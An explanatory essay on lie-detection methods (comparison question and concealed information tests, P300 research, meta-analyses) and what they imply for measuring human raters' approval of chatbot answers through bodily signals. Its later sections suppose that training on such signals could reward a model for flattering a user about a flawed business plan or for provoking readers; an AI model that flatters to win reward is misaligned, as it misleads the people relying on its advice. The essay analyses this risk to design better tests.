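| All rounds | −7 | −3 | +1 | −9 |

The clerk reacts more strongly to the questions about the safe, and the examiner concludes that the clerk is lying. The sensors work and the arithmetic is correct, but the examiner wrongly assumes that only a lie could have caused the stronger reaction.

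### The premise that fails

The verdict depends on three premises:

1. Lying about the crime causes a stronger mental reaction than answering the comparison question.
2. The reaction shows in breathing, skin conductance or blood pressure.
3. Nothing else makes a person react more strongly to the relevant question than to the comparison question.

The first two premises are reasonable as statements about averages. The National Research Council concluded that polygraph tests about specific events distinguish lies from truth well above chance, at least among people untrained in beating them. For individuals, even the second premise is doubtful. Physiological channels are only weakly correlated, and during some tasks a person's heart rate and skin conductance move in opposite directions. The same stressful event can also affect two people's bodies very differently.

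The third premise is false, and the clerk is a realistic counterexample. The National Research Council gives the example of weapons scientists who are asked "Have you committed espionage?" Some innocent scientists might well react more to this than to being asked whether they ever took something that did not belong to them. A witness to a violent crime may also react strongly while truthfully describing it. People who think the examiner suspects them may also react more to the relevant questions, whether or not they did anything.

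A 1967 experiment shows more directly that a strong reaction does not require a lie. Participants picked one item from a set, as in the card demonstration. Some denied picking any, so they lied only about the one they had picked. Others claimed to have picked them all, which made the picked item the only one they told the truth about. The National Research Council recounts that the picked item produced a distinctive reaction in both groups. Having chosen the item made it matter enough to participants to cause the reaction, so a card demonstration can impress the clerk without detecting his lie.

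Even the theories that examiners use to justify the test imply that innocent people will sometimes fail it. One theory is that the reaction comes from fear of punishment, but an innocent person may fear punishment too. Another is that it comes from a conflict between the habit of telling the truth and the wish to deny it, but a truthful person may also feel conflict with an examiner who keeps asking the same question. A third is that the reaction is a conditioned response, a reflex acquired through earlier experience, which could include being falsely accused. The committee found no studies that tested these theories against one another. It called the theoretical rationale "quite weak" and found no serious attempt to establish the test's construct validity, that is, to show that the test measures what it is supposed to measure.

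Polygraph experiments can hide this problem because they answer a different question from the examiner's. Researchers typically have some people lie and others tell the truth, then compare their reactions. This gives the probability of a strong reaction if someone is lying, whereas the examiner needs the probability that someone is lying if the reaction is strong. Reasoning backwards from the bodily signal to the mental state is known as reverse inference. The two probabilities are related by Bayes' rule, in which R stands for reacting more to the relevant questions:

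$$P(\text{lie} \mid R) = \frac{P(R \mid \text{lie})\,P(\text{lie})}{P(R \mid \text{lie})\,P(\text{lie}) + P(R \mid \text{truth})\,P(\text{truth})}$$

Suppose half the people tested are lying, and 80% of the liars react more to the relevant questions. If 20% of the truthful people do too, there is an 80% chance that a person who reacts this way is lying. If the truthful people are as frightened as the clerk and 60% of them react this way, the chance falls to 57%, even though the liars react the same way as before. An examiner therefore needs to know what makes truthful people react, and the National Research Council found very little research on this.

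### What the comparison questions control for

Defenders of the test object that it already allows for nervousness. The American Polygraph Association's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2023) says that everyone who takes the test is nervous, and that the examiner looks only for changes from this heightened state, which becomes the person's normal pattern during testing. It also says there is no evidence that anxiety itself makes truthful people fail. Nelson adds that truthful people are expected to react somewhat to relevant questions, but that the result depends on whether they react more to the comparison questions, so each person serves as their own control.

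This is a good answer to one version of the objection. Let g be the person's general nervousness, r the extra reaction to the relevant question, and c the extra reaction to the comparison question. If these simply add up, then the difference that the examiner scores is

$$(g + r) - (g + c) = r - c$$

General nervousness, g, drops out, so a jittery person gets the same score as a calm one with the same r and c. Subtracting the clerk's reaction to the comparison question removes his dislike of the cuff, the room and the examiner, but it leaves his fear of being blamed for this particular theft, which is part of r and produced the false result. Nervousness drops out only if it adds the same amount to both reactions. If it multiplies them instead, the difference is g(r − c), and a nervous innocent person who fears the relevant question more than the comparison question will get a worse score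 than a calm one.

A proper control would match the relevant question in every respect except the lie. "Did you take the money from the safe?" and "Have you ever stolen anything?" differ in subject, seriousness and the consequences of being disbelieved. An innocent person can easily tell which question is the dangerous one. Iacono (2001), in *Forensic "Lie Detection"*, argues that the test's assumptions are implausible and bias it against the innocent. Nelson accepts that comparison questions are not controls "in the strictest sense", but maintains that they do a similar job. They can do so only if the examiner finds one that worries each innocent person at least as much as the accusation does. The National Research Council found no independent evidence from staged crimes that comparison questions have this effect.

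Some defenders of the test have looked for a better theory. Nelson rejects the old explanation based on fear, partly because it would require the sensors to tell one emotion from another, and the research does not support that. Nelson prefers "differential salience", the idea that people react most to the questions that matter most to them. This fits the card experiment well and can explain why the test often works. But the relevant question can also matter most to a truthful person, as the question about the safe does to the innocent clerk.

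In 2015, Palmatier and Rovner proposed that the Comparison Question Test detects orienting responses, which are the body's reactions to anything new or personally significant. Ben-Shakhar, Gamer and colleagues replied in *Preliminary Process Theory does not validate the Comparison Question Test* that no psychological theory can make up for the test's lack of proper control and standardisation. The proposal also fits poorly with examiners' practice of going over the relevant questions beforehand. The National Research Council had pointed out in 2003 that orienting responses fade with familiarity, so this practice should weaken the test if the proposal is right.

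Many useful tests came into use before anyone could explain them, and the National Research Council accepts that a good record can justify confidence in a psychological test. A defender of lie detection might therefore point to results instead of theory, but those results cover only people and situations like those already studied. Knowing the mechanism would help examiners predict where else the test will work and where it will fail. Developers who measure approval would need the same knowledge whenever a new model writes answers unlike those on which they checked their decoder.

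### Whether the body distinguishes one feeling from another

Measuring approval depends on the same three conditions: approving of an answer has to cause some reaction, the reaction has to show in the recording, and nothing else about the answer or the reader may produce the same signal. Even the American Polygraph Association says that the polygraph suits questions about what people have done and is "not the proper tool" for assessing attitudes or opinions, and an opinion is what a developer wants to measure. EEG and facial sensors might do better, but more precise measurements do not help if several mental states produce the same signal, a problem the National Research Council also saw in lie tests that use brain activity.

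Research on emotion can help check the third link, since approval would be easier to recognise if each feeling produced its own pattern in the body. *Context-aware experience sampling reveals the scale of variation in affective experience* calls this idea the "fingerprints hypothesis". Classical theories hold that anger, fear and other emotions each have a characteristic pattern of heart, sweat and breathing activity, and that variation comes from outside the emotion, for example from social rules about what to show. The rival view holds that the variation is part of the emotion. An angry person may shout, cry or sit very still, and each makes different physical demands.

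In a 2018 meta-analysis, *Emotion fingerprints or emotion populations?*, Erika Siegel, Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues could not confirm that each emotion has its own physiological fingerprint. An earlier version of the analysis, which Barrett describes in *Peripheral physiological changes during emotion*, a note to her book *How Emotions Are Made*, combined 223 studies with nearly 22,000 participants. Reactions within each emotion varied so much from study to study that the analysis detected no fingerprint. In Medical Xpress' *Scientists disconfirm belief that humans' physiological reaction to emotions are uniform* (2018), a researcher named Harrison called the work perhaps the most ambitious attempt yet at the question and saw a need to reconsider the whole idea of emotion-specific patterns.

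Supporters of the classical view can reply that laboratory experiments seldom provoke intense emotions, so the patterns may be too faint to find. If so, approval would be at least as hard to detect, because a chatbot's answer about tax forms will provoke even weaker emotions.

*Dynamic autonomic nervous system states arise during emotions* offers some evidence on the other side. Healthy older adults watched short video clips meant to evoke five emotions. The analysis looked for recurring bodily states without using information about which clip was playing, and some states appeared more often during certain clips. This suggests that the body's reactions are not just noise. But everyone saw the clips in the same order, so the study could not rule out fatigue or other effects of timing. A state could also be more common during sad clips without being specific to sadness.

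Accurate decoders do not show that a signal is specific either. According to *Comparing supervised and unsupervised approaches to emotion categorization*, researchers usually start with a list of emotions, choose films or stories that evoke typical examples of each, and train a decoder to tell the resulting recordings apart. They then treat its success as evidence that each emotion has a biological signature. But they have chosen examples that differ as much as possible, and the decoder can use any of those differences. The image study had a similar weakness because it discarded every picture that viewers rated inconsistently.

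Brain recordings have the same problem. The amygdala is involved in fear and the insula in disgust, but *A Bayesian Model of Category-Specific Emotional Brain Responses* describes these regions as neither necessary nor sufficient for the feelings. It proposes instead that emotions arise from activity across widespread networks, which also serve attention, memory and other functions. Donoso's term B is the response of the brain's valuation regions. A strong response there likewise counts as approval only if other things, such as a reader's interest in the topic, do not also produce it.

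None of this rules out a decoder for a single rater. Researchers who failed to find fingerprints were looking for patterns that hold across people and studies, but a decoder trained on one person's ratings could use patterns specific to that person's body. It would still have to separate approval from everything that accompanies it in the training data.

### Arousal, pleasantness and surprise

Researchers have had more success matching physiological signals to two broad dimensions of feeling than to separate emotions. These dimensions are arousal, or how strongly a person is stirred, and valence, or how pleasant or unpleasant the feeling is. According to the summary in *Psychophysiological Effects of Downregulating Negative Emotions*, skin conductance and pupil size mostly follow arousal, while facial muscle activity follows valence.

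Skin conductance is therefore a poor measure of approval by itself. It may rise because an answer is funny, insulting or alarming, and the National Research Council notes that so many things trigger it that the cause is hard to isolate. Rewarding a model for higher skin conductance would teach it to excite its readers, while rewarding lower skin conductance would favor dull answers. The signal could still help show when something in an answer mattered to the reader, as long as another source showed whether the reader liked it.

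The face is a better candidate. Sensors on the skin can detect activity in the corrugator, the muscle that draws the eyebrows together, even when an onlooker would see no frown. The corrugator tends to be more active during unpleasant experiences, and the muscle that pulls up the corners of the mouth during pleasant ones. But people also frown when they concentrate, so an excellent but difficult explanation could produce the same reading as an irritating one. They also smile out of politeness, and the bodily measure was supposed to remove that kind of insincerity. Even a perfect measure of pleasantness would not measure approval, since readers can approve of an answer they did not enjoy.

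Error-related potentials seem closer to what a developer wants, but a mistake usually comes as a surprise, so the signal may reflect the surprise and not the disapproval. Suppose a reader expects an answer of quality e, on a scale from 0 to 10, and gets one of quality q. The surprise is

$$\delta = q - e$$

Psychologists disagree about whether brain responses of this kind mainly follow outcomes worse than expected (a negative δ) or unexpected outcomes in general (a large δ in either direction). A reader who expects an 8 and gets a 3 should produce a response on both accounts. A reader who expects a 3 and gets an 8 should produce a strong response only on the second account, and a decoder might then mistake delight for disapproval.

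Under both accounts, a reader who expects a 3 and gets a 3 has a δ of zero, so the answer should produce little response even though the reader thinks it is bad. After an hour of poor answers, the reader may still disapprove of each one without being surprised. An explicit rating would record that disapproval, but an error-related potential might not.

The KAIST decoder can distinguish a reaction to a wrong goal from a reaction to an unexpected method, which gives some reason for optimism. Surprise without disapproval evidently produces a distinct signal, and a decoder may be able to separate the two. Also varying how common mistakes are would make the test harder and more informative. When an AI makes mistakes on only a fifth of its attempts, a decoder can do well just by detecting rare events. When the AI is wrong four times out of five, successes are rare, and a decoder that really detects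 disapproval should still pick out the mistakes.

### The unwelcome truth

The differences between these signals and approval matter most when a good answer is unpleasant. A woman asks a chatbot whether her business plan is ready for investors, and she expects it to say yes. One possible answer is that the plan counts the same income twice and the business would lose money, which is true. Another is that the plan is excellent and investors will love it, which is false. If the signals follow arousal, pleasantness and surprise, they should look roughly like this:

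| Measure | True, unwelcome answer | False, flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| Skin conductance | Rises sharply | Changes little |
| Frowning muscle | More active | Less active |
| Error-related potential | Probably strong | Probably weak |
| Her rating after checking the plan | High | Low |

A developer who read the first three rows as disapproval would reward the flattery. Combining the signals would not help, because they all point to the same wrong conclusion about her considered opinion. Averaging over other readers with flawed business plans would not help either, because they would probably react in the same way.

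Her explicit feedback might be wrong as well. If she rates the answers immediately, she may click on the flattering one, and the bodily measure would do no worse. But a deliberate rating can include second thoughts. She can wince at an unwelcome answer, check the figures and then give it full marks, while the recording of the wince stays the same. A developer therefore has to decide whether "approval" means how an answer feels at first or what the reader thinks of it on reflection. Bodily measures may be quite informative about the first reaction, but a chatbot that people rely on for business advice needs to do well on the considered judgment.

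Overall accuracy can hide the problem because good answers are usually welcome. If readers welcome 85% of good answers and 15% of bad ones, a decoder that detects only whether the reader welcomes an answer will tell good answers from bad with 85% accuracy. But it will misclassify every good answer that readers don't welcome and every bad answer that they do.

Developers can test for this failure with a fairly simple experiment. Readers see answers that are true and welcome, true and unwelcome, false and welcome, or false and unwelcome, and give each a considered rating after they have had time to check the facts. If the decoder's output changes with welcomeness but not with truth, it has learned to detect welcome answers rather than true ones. Developers can also match the answers in length, tone and difficulty, so that they differ only in truth or welcomeness. A polygraph examiner cannot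 match questions this closely, because no other question carries the same threat for the clerk as the one about the safe.

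## How the concealed information test narrows the question

An examiner can treat the clerk more fairly by not asking whether he took the money. Suppose the thief dropped a scarf beside the safe, and the manager picked it up and told only the police. The examiner tells the clerk that the thief left something behind, then names a glove, a torch, a scarf, a cap and a key ring. The thief probably knows which one it was. An innocent clerk may dread the whole test, but he has no reason to dread the scarf more than the cap.

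David Lykken, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, published the concealed information test in 1959. Older papers call it the guilty knowledge test. The examiner presents true details, called probes, among equally plausible false ones, called irrelevant items. If a person consistently reacts more strongly to the probes, the examiner concludes that the person recognises them. The examiner only has to assume that people react more to things they recognise as important, which is much safer than assuming that lying has its own effect on the body.

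The clerk's fear of being blamed counted against him in the comparison question test, but in the concealed information test it affects his reactions to all five items alike, so it cancels out when the examiner compares them. This holds even if nervousness multiplies his reactions, because the difference between them is zero on average.

The concealed information test supports a narrower conclusion than a test for lying, because it can only indicate that someone recognises a detail of the crime. The clerk might recognise the scarf because a colleague told him about it, and his reaction would then look like the thief's. The test also can't distinguish guilty from innocent people when both know the same details, for example when police want to find out which of several robbers fired a shot.

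### The odds of failing an innocent person

With five items per question, an innocent person has a one-in-five chance of reacting most to the probe. The chance of doing so on all six questions of a test is

$$\left(\frac{1}{5}\right)^6 = \frac{1}{15{,}625} \approx 0.006\%$$

An examiner who insisted on six out of six would miss most guilty people, however. If a guilty person reacts most to the probe on 70% of questions, the chance of a perfect score is only about 12%. Requiring at least four out of six raises the detection rate to about 74%, and an innocent person still seldom fails:

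$$\sum_{k=4}^{6}\binom{6}{k}(0.2)^k(0.8)^{6-k} \approx 1.7\%$$

These figures assume that the innocent person knows none of the answers. Suppose a newspaper has printed three of the six details, and an innocent reader reacts most to each of them. The reader then fails if they react most to the probe on at least one of the other three questions, which has a chance of 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%.

The items also have to be equally striking. If the probe is the only expensive object on each list, an innocent person might react most to it 40% of the time, which raises the chance of failing from 1.7% to about 18%. Finally, the calculation treats the questions as independent. Someone who tends to react most to the first item on any list would fail every question if the examiner always read the probe first.

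Japanese police examiners take precautions against these problems. According to *Broadening the Use of the Concealed Information Test in the Field* (2019), they show the person every item beforehand and drop a question if the person admits to knowing the answer. They also ask whether any item worries the person for another reason. Someone who bought a watch a few days ago may react to "watch" in a question about stolen goods, so the examiner replaces that item or discards the question. Examiners also change the order of the items each time they repeat a question.

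Lykken first tried the method on 49 students, some of whom had acted out a murder, a theft or both. Each student listened to six questions about each crime while electrodes measured skin conductance. A question earned two points if the student reacted most strongly to the probe and one point if the reaction to the probe was second strongest. A total above six out of twelve counted as guilty. This rule correctly classified 44 of the 50 cases in which the student had committed the crime and all 48 in which the student had not.

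### Reading recognition from brain waves

Sweating is a slow and indirect sign of recognition. Japanese examiners leave 20 to 30 seconds between items so that one reaction can fade before the next begins. EEG responses are much faster, so an EEG test can present many more items. *P300 in detecting concealed information and deception* (Rosenfeld, 2019) reviews three decades of tests that detect recognition using an EEG response called the P300, many from Rosenfeld's own laboratory at Northwestern University.

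In the original version, the three-stimulus protocol, words appear on a screen one at a time. About 15% are probes, 70% are irrelevant items, and 15% are targets. A target is an irrelevant item that the experimenter has chosen in advance. The participant presses one button for targets and another for everything else. Because any word might be a target, the participant has to read them all. The experimenter discards the results of anyone who keeps missing targets.

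The P300 is a brain response to items that are both rare and meaningful. Each irrelevant word can appear exactly as often as the probe, so the probe is rare only to a person who recognises it. The thief sees the scarf as an occasional meaningful item among irrelevant ones, while the innocent clerk sees it as one of five or more irrelevant items.

In one of the first experiments, ten students each pretended to steal an item from a box and then denied recognising it. Nine of them produced a P300 to the stolen item but not to the irrelevant ones. The experimenters tested no innocent students, so the result gives an estimate of sensitivity (90%) but not of specificity.

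A single P300 is hard to see because the brain's other activity is often larger. Suppose recognition adds 5 microvolts to the wave, while the noise in one reading has a standard deviation of 10. Averaging 30 probe readings and 30 irrelevant readings reduces the noise in the difference between them to

$$10\sqrt{\frac{1}{30} + \frac{1}{30}} \approx 2.6 \text{ microvolts}$$

The 5-microvolt difference is now about twice the noise. Early tests repeated each word 20 to 40 times for this reason.

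The examiner still needs a verdict on one person, and repeating the whole session a hundred times to see how much the result varies is out of the question. A computer can imitate the repetition by resampling, also called bootstrapping:

1. The program draws readings at random from the person's probe trials, returning each one before drawing the next, so that it may use some readings twice and others not at all.
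2. It averages them and measures the P300.
3. It does the same with the irrelevant trials and subtracts the second P300 from the first.
4. It repeats these steps 100 times and counts how often the probe's P300 was larger.

If the probe wins at least 90 times, the examiner concludes that the person recognises it. In the example above, a measured difference of 5 microvolts would win about 97 times out of 100. A difference of 3 would win about 88 times, and the person would pass. The expected count for an innocent person is 50, but about one in ten should reach 90 or more by chance. The cut-off is therefore quite lenient compared with Lykken's scoring.

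The verdict also depends on how the program measures and compares P300s. It can measure the P300 from the resting level to the peak, or from the peak to the bottom of the dip that follows. Rosenfeld reports that the peak-to-dip measure is 25% to 35% more accurate and that other laboratories have confirmed its advantage. The probe's P300 can also be larger than the average for the irrelevant items but smaller than the P300 for one of them, so a stricter test compares the probe with the irrelevant item that has the largest P300.

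### Separating the two tasks

In the three-stimulus protocol, a guilty person has to decide whether each word is a target, and may also recognise it as the probe. Experiments had shown that a second task reduces the P300 because it takes up some of the person's attention. Rosenfeld, Labkovsky and colleagues (2008), in *The Complex Trial Protocol (CTP)*, reasoned that the target task was weakening the response the test was designed to detect.

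The Complex Trial Protocol puts the two tasks in sequence. A probe or an irrelevant word appears in white for 0.3 seconds, and the participant presses the same "I saw it" button for either. The screen goes dark for 1.1 to 1.55 seconds. The word then returns in colour, and the participant presses one button if it is green, the target colour, and another if it isn't. The test uses the P300 that follows the white word, when the participant has nothing to decide. Every 20 to 30 trials, the experimenter interrupts and asks which word just appeared, so the participant cannot safely ignore the white words.

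The researchers tested 12 students on their family surnames, their mothers' first names and their home towns. Without countermeasures, the protocol detected 11 of the 12, even by the stricter comparison with the largest irrelevant response. With so few people, that result is compatible with a true sensitivity anywhere from about 62% to nearly 100%. Another group found similar accuracy in *An independent validation of the EEG based complex trial protocol*, where they tested students on their surnames and correctly classified 15 of the 16 who saw their own name and all 14 who did not.

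*Assigned Versus Random Countermeasure-Like Responses in the P300-Based Complex Trial Protocol* (Meixner, Rosenfeld and colleagues, 2009) tested the reasoning behind the protocol by making the first half of each trial harder again. When participants could press any button at random after the first word, the test detected 11 of 12. When they had to remember which button belonged to which word, it detected only 8 of 15. The groups were small, but the theory predicts this drop. It matters for recording EEG while people do other work, because a rater checking an answer for errors may produce a weaker P300 than one just reading it.

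### Accuracy without countermeasures

Early studies of the three-stimulus protocol reported overall accuracies of 85% to 100%, according to Rosenfeld. Some of those participants had practised the details until they knew them perfectly, which a real thief wouldn't do. One early experiment avoided this by testing students on whether they had really cheated in exams and giving them an apparently private checklist to fill in only afterwards. The test was about 87% accurate.

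Later results were often much worse. In a 2008 experiment by Mertens and Allen, the test detected only 47% of guilty participants who used no countermeasures. Forgetting also lowers accuracy. When witnesses to a filmed theft looked at faces, their P300s identified the thief 83% of the time after an hour but only 58% after a week.

In *Mock crime application of the Complex Trial Protocol (CTP) P300-based concealed information test* (2011), participants learned what they were stealing only during a staged theft, and the test classified 92% of them correctly. But *Review of recent studies and issues regarding the P300-based complex trial protocol* (2013) reports that accuracy in mock crimes then fell from 90% to 75%. Researchers restored it by giving participants feedback during the test and by adding measures of other brain waves and separate tests of association. Some of the recovered accuracy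 therefore came from evidence other than the P300.

People know their own surname far better than an object they once took from a drawer, which probably explains much of the decline. Knappe, Ullsperger and Kirschner, in *Decoding deception with the P300* (2025), combined 54 sets of laboratory results and measured how far apart guilty and innocent people scored, in standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve with equal spread in both groups, a gap of d converts to an area under the curve as follows, where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value:

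$$\text{Area under the curve} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

The average gap was 1.59, which corresponds to an area of about 0.87. The gap was 1.95 (area 0.92) for personal details such as names and birthdays, but only 1.11 (area 0.78) for mock crimes. Results varied so much that a new study would be expected to find a gap anywhere from 0.31 to 2.87, which is from slightly better than guessing to nearly perfect.

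They also estimated the influence of each factor with the others held constant. For tests without countermeasures, their estimates imply these gaps, with the area under the curve in brackets:

| Details in the test | Three-stimulus protocol | Complex Trial Protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Mock crime | 1.30 (0.82) | 1.24 (0.81) |
| Personal details | 1.75 (0.89) | 2.35 (0.95) |

Separating the tasks seems to help with personal details, though the gain is statistically uncertain. With mock crimes it makes practically no difference unless people use countermeasures. The first impressive results came from tests with surnames and home towns, so they were a poor guide to how the protocol would perform with the details of a crime. Most participants were healthy young adults. Many studies tested no innocent people, so the analysis had to rely on simulated or expected results for that group.

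Skin conductance is a useful comparison because it works with the same questions. *The validity of psychophysiological detection of information with the Guilty Knowledge Test*, a 2003 meta-analysis, found an average gap of 2.09 in mock crimes and 3.12 in the ten studies closest to ideal conditions. A 2014 meta-analysis by Meijer and colleagues found a smaller gap for skin conductance, 1.55, and 1.89 for the P300. But the P300 did better only with personal details and had no advantage over skin conductance in mock crimes.

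This suggests that the questions matter more than the sensor. A polygraph examiner can improve the test a great deal with the same equipment by switching from accusations to lists of matched details.

### Police work in Japan and Israel

Japan is the only country where police use the test widely. About 100 examiners there use it in some 5,000 cases a year, and they don't use the comparison question test. They record sweating, breathing, heart rate and pulse rather than brain waves, which are harder to measure outside a laboratory, so their experience doesn't show how well the P300 would work on suspects.

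The examiners mostly judge the recordings by eye. *Broadening the Use of the Concealed Information Test in the Field* describes an experiment in which 36 of them scored recordings from 152 volunteers without knowing which 80 had committed a mock crime. They called about a fifth of the cases inconclusive. Of the rest, they identified 86.4% of the guilty and cleared 94.5% of the innocent.

In real cases, Japanese examiners often have different aims from researchers. *The Concealed Information Test in the Laboratory Versus Japanese Field Practice* (2015) finds important differences in how the two groups design the test, analyse it and draw conclusions. Researchers usually combine the responses to all the questions into one verdict, while Japanese examiners tend to interpret each question separately. For example, a suspect who recognises the time and place of a theft, but not where the stolen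 object had been, may only have driven the car. Examiners also use the test to look for facts that the police don't have. If a woman is missing, they may name several cities and see whether the suspect reacts to one of them. Nobody knows in advance which item is the probe, so investigators have to treat the result as a lead and search.

Israeli studies of police cases from 1990 and 1992 are less encouraging about guilty suspects. The test cleared more than 90% of innocent suspects but missed from about a quarter to more than half of the guilty ones. *Validity of the concealed information test in realistic contexts*, a review of such field studies, also reports relatively large false negative rates. Some thieves never notice the details that police later choose for the test. In laboratory studies, by comparison, the test misses about 19% of guilty participants and wrongly implicates about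 4% of innocent ones.

The test's results depend on who is tested as well as on the details used. In *The effect of age-related decline in physiological activity on the concealed information test* (2026), Orthey, Tsuyama and colleagues tested 28 people aged 62 to 80 who had memorised the number on a card. Breathing did not reveal the number, and nine participants showed no measurable skin response in at least one part of the test. Heart rate revealed the number only after the researchers corrected for lingering reactions to the previous item. Developers who calibrate a measure of approval on students should expect similar problems with older raters.

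### The dispute over brain fingerprinting

Lawrence Farwell has marketed a P300 test as "brain fingerprinting". He published an early version with Emanuel Donchin in 1991. They tested four people who had admitted to minor wrongdoing, and students who had taken part in a mock espionage plot. The probes produced P300s, and Farwell has since reported very low error rates.

Rosenfeld objects that the participants had too much practice. The four wrongdoers had already discussed their offences with parents, administrators and campus security, and the students had rehearsed the plot until they made no mistakes. The P300s may therefore show that people recognise facts they have gone over repeatedly, which reveals little about whether someone would recognise a scarf they saw once in the dark.

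The two sides also disagree about the calculation. Farwell and Donchin tested whether the shape of the probe's wave was more like the target's wave, which everyone should produce, or more like the irrelevant wave. The other method tests whether the probe's P300 is larger than the irrelevant one. Rosenfeld's laboratory applied both methods to the same recordings. In a mock crime, comparing sizes detected 9 of 11 guilty participants, and comparing shapes detected 6. In a test with birth dates, comparing sizes detected 12 of 13 participants, and comparing shapes detected 9. Comparing shapes can fail when a person recognises the probe slightly sooner or later than the target, because the two waves don't line up.

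Farwell attributes the higher error rates of other laboratories to their departures from his original method. He may be right, and Rosenfeld, who developed a rival protocol, is not a neutral judge. But a method that works only when its promoter runs it is of limited use to a court. An independent laboratory could settle much of the argument by following Farwell's procedure exactly, with participants who learned the details only once, without rehearsal.

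### What a matched control for approval would look like

To copy the concealed information test, a developer would need outputs that differ only in whether the rater approves of them. An answer the rater likes usually differs from one the rater dislikes in many other ways, and even careful editing leaves some of those differences. Lykken's test avoids this problem because the word "scarf" is the same for the thief and the clerk, who differ only in what they know.

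A developer could arrange something similar by giving raters different goals. Half of them ask a chatbot for a vegetarian dinner and the other half for a dinner with meat. Everyone sees the same two recipes, A for lentil stew and B for beef stew. Let t_A and t_B be the reactions that the recipes cause in any reader, and let a be the extra reaction that comes with approval. The difference between the reactions to A and B is t_A + a − t_B in the vegetarian group and t_A − t_B − a in the other group. Subtracting one from the other and halving the result gives

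$$\frac{(t_A + a - t_B) - (t_A - t_B - a)}{2} = a$$

The length, style and difficulty of the recipes cancel out if they affect both groups equally. But a still includes anything that goes along with approval in both groups. A recipe that fits the request may also hold the reader's attention better or be easier to imagine cooking, and swapping the goals cannot remove those effects.

The P300 would be a bad choice of signal even in this design, because it marks significance rather than liking. A target in the three-stimulus protocol may be a word that means nothing to the participant, yet it produces a P300 because the experimenter has assigned it a button. Knappe and colleagues think the wave in these tests probably combines several processes, including the effort of concealment, recall and emotional reactions. A concealed information test can still work despite this mixture, because in an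 innocent person the probe should not trigger any of these processes more than the other items do.

Because loved and hated answers can both produce a large P300, its size alone can't measure approval. Suppose ordinary answers produce a P300 of 4 microvolts, while answers that a rater loves or hates produce one of 10. A decoder that uses only P300 size would have an area under the curve of 1, a perfect score, when tested on loved and ordinary answers. On loved and hated answers, the area would be 0.5, which is no better than guessing. The decoder would also rank every hated answer above every ordinary one. If training rewarded larger P300s, an insult could receive as much reward as a brilliant explanation.

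The P300 is also hard to measure for a chatbot's answer because the signal only becomes readable when averaged over many repetitions. A test can show a word like "scarf" 30 times in a few minutes, but nobody would react the same way to a chatbot's answer on each of 30 readings. Averaging over 30 raters who each read the answer once would work for training, but it cannot show whether a particular rater's click was sincere.

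Lykken's narrower kind of question may carry over better than the P300 does. A developer could put a wrong date in an answer and later show the rater that date among several equally plausible ones. A larger P300 to the planted date would suggest that the rater had read the sentence containing it, but not that the rater knew the date was wrong or cared. Most raters have no reason to hide what they read, so the developer could learn the same thing by asking a quiz question. Recording the P300 would be worth the trouble only for raters who could answer correctly but would pretend they couldn't, and such people are much rarer among paid annotators than among suspects.

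## What the accuracy figures are checked against

Most accuracy figures for the concealed information test come from laboratories, where the experimenter knows who committed the mock theft. The comparison question test has a much longer record with real suspects, and its published accuracy is slightly higher in real cases than in laboratories, even though real cases are messier. One likely reason is that researchers seldom learn which suspects were lying, and are more likely to learn it when the test was right.

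### What the reviews found

The National Research Council's committee found 194 studies of polygraph accuracy but could use only 57. A usable study had to include both guilty and innocent people, establish who was guilty independently of the test, and have the recordings scored by someone who didn't know who was guilty. Few of the 57 reached the quality that American science funders normally expect.

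The National Research Council reported a median area under the curve of 0.86 for 52 sets of laboratory results, which covered 3,099 tests. The middle half fell between 0.81 and 0.91. Seven sets from real investigations, covering 582 tests, had a median of 0.89 and ranged from 0.711 to 0.999. In the laboratory, concealed information tests did slightly better than comparison question tests (0.88 against 0.85), but chance could explain the difference.

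The spread between studies is as important as the medians. When researchers set the cut-off so that about 10% of truthful people failed, the tests caught between 43% and 100% of the liars. The committee found that the size, quality, funding and date of the studies explained little of this variation. Newer studies were no more accurate than older ones. The committee described the accuracy of tests about a specific incident as "well above chance, though well below perfection". It thought the published figures overstate accuracy in practice, but could not tell by how much.

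People often turn these results into percentages. In a podcast debate, CREST's *The Polygraph*, the psychiatrist Don Grubin says that the committee reported accuracy of 80–90% for tests about a single issue. But an area under the curve is not a percentage of correct verdicts. Suppose that half the people tested are lying, that scores follow bell curves of equal width, and that the examiner puts the cut-off midway between the two averages. Then

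$$\text{share correct} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{2}\right), \qquad d = \sqrt{2}\;\Phi^{-1}(\text{area})$$

where d is again the gap between the groups in standard deviations. An area of 0.86 gives about 78% correct verdicts, and the range from 0.81 to 0.91 gives 73% to 83%. Grubin's opponent in the debate, the psychologist Aldert Vrij, has a further complaint. Examiners quote figures from tests about one known incident, Vrij says, when they are promoting much vaguer tests, such as asking sex offenders whether they have done anything worrying lately.

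Later reviews by supporters of the test are more favourable. *Meta-Analytic Survey of Criterion Accuracy of Validated Polygraph Techniques*, a 2011 review by Gougler, Nelson and colleagues for the American Polygraph Association, combined 45 samples. It put accuracy at 89% for tests about a single event and 85% for tests that cover several issues. The review covered only techniques the association regarded as validated, so it does not describe polygraph testing in general.

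Honts, Thurber and Handler (2021), in *A Comprehensive Meta-Analysis of the Comparison Question Polygraph Test*, covered much more research, analysing 138 sets of results. They classed each test outcome as deceptive, inconclusive or truthful and correlated it with whether the person was guilty. The average correlation was 0.69, which they convert to an area under the ROC curve of 0.91. In eleven typical studies, 86% of the conclusive verdicts were correct, but 18% of innocent people and 10% of guilty people had inconclusive outcomes.

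Critics argue in *Current status of forensic lie detection with the comparison question technique* (2019) that research has improved little since 2003, that the test's error rate is still unknown, and that its supporters misrepresent what the committee found. The dispute is mainly about how researchers decided who was lying, rather than a lack of newer data, since Honts and colleagues found 59 sets of results that the committee had not seen.

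### Staged thefts and real suspects

Participants who fail a test about a staged theft face almost no consequences, and nobody knows whether this makes the accuracy figures too high or too low. The threat of prison may make a liar react more strongly than a student playing a thief, which would make real lies easier to detect. It may also make an innocent person react more strongly, which would make false accusations more common.

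Honts and colleagues found that the correlation between verdict and guilt was 0.61 when participants had no stated incentive, 0.65 when they could win something, and 0.76 when the test had real consequences. They conclude that experiments, if anything, underestimate the test's accuracy. But nearly all the results with real consequences came from real investigations, where researchers also had to establish guilt differently. Among the experiments alone, an incentive made no statistically significant difference. The increase to 0.76 could therefore come from the higher stakes or from the different method of establishing guilt.

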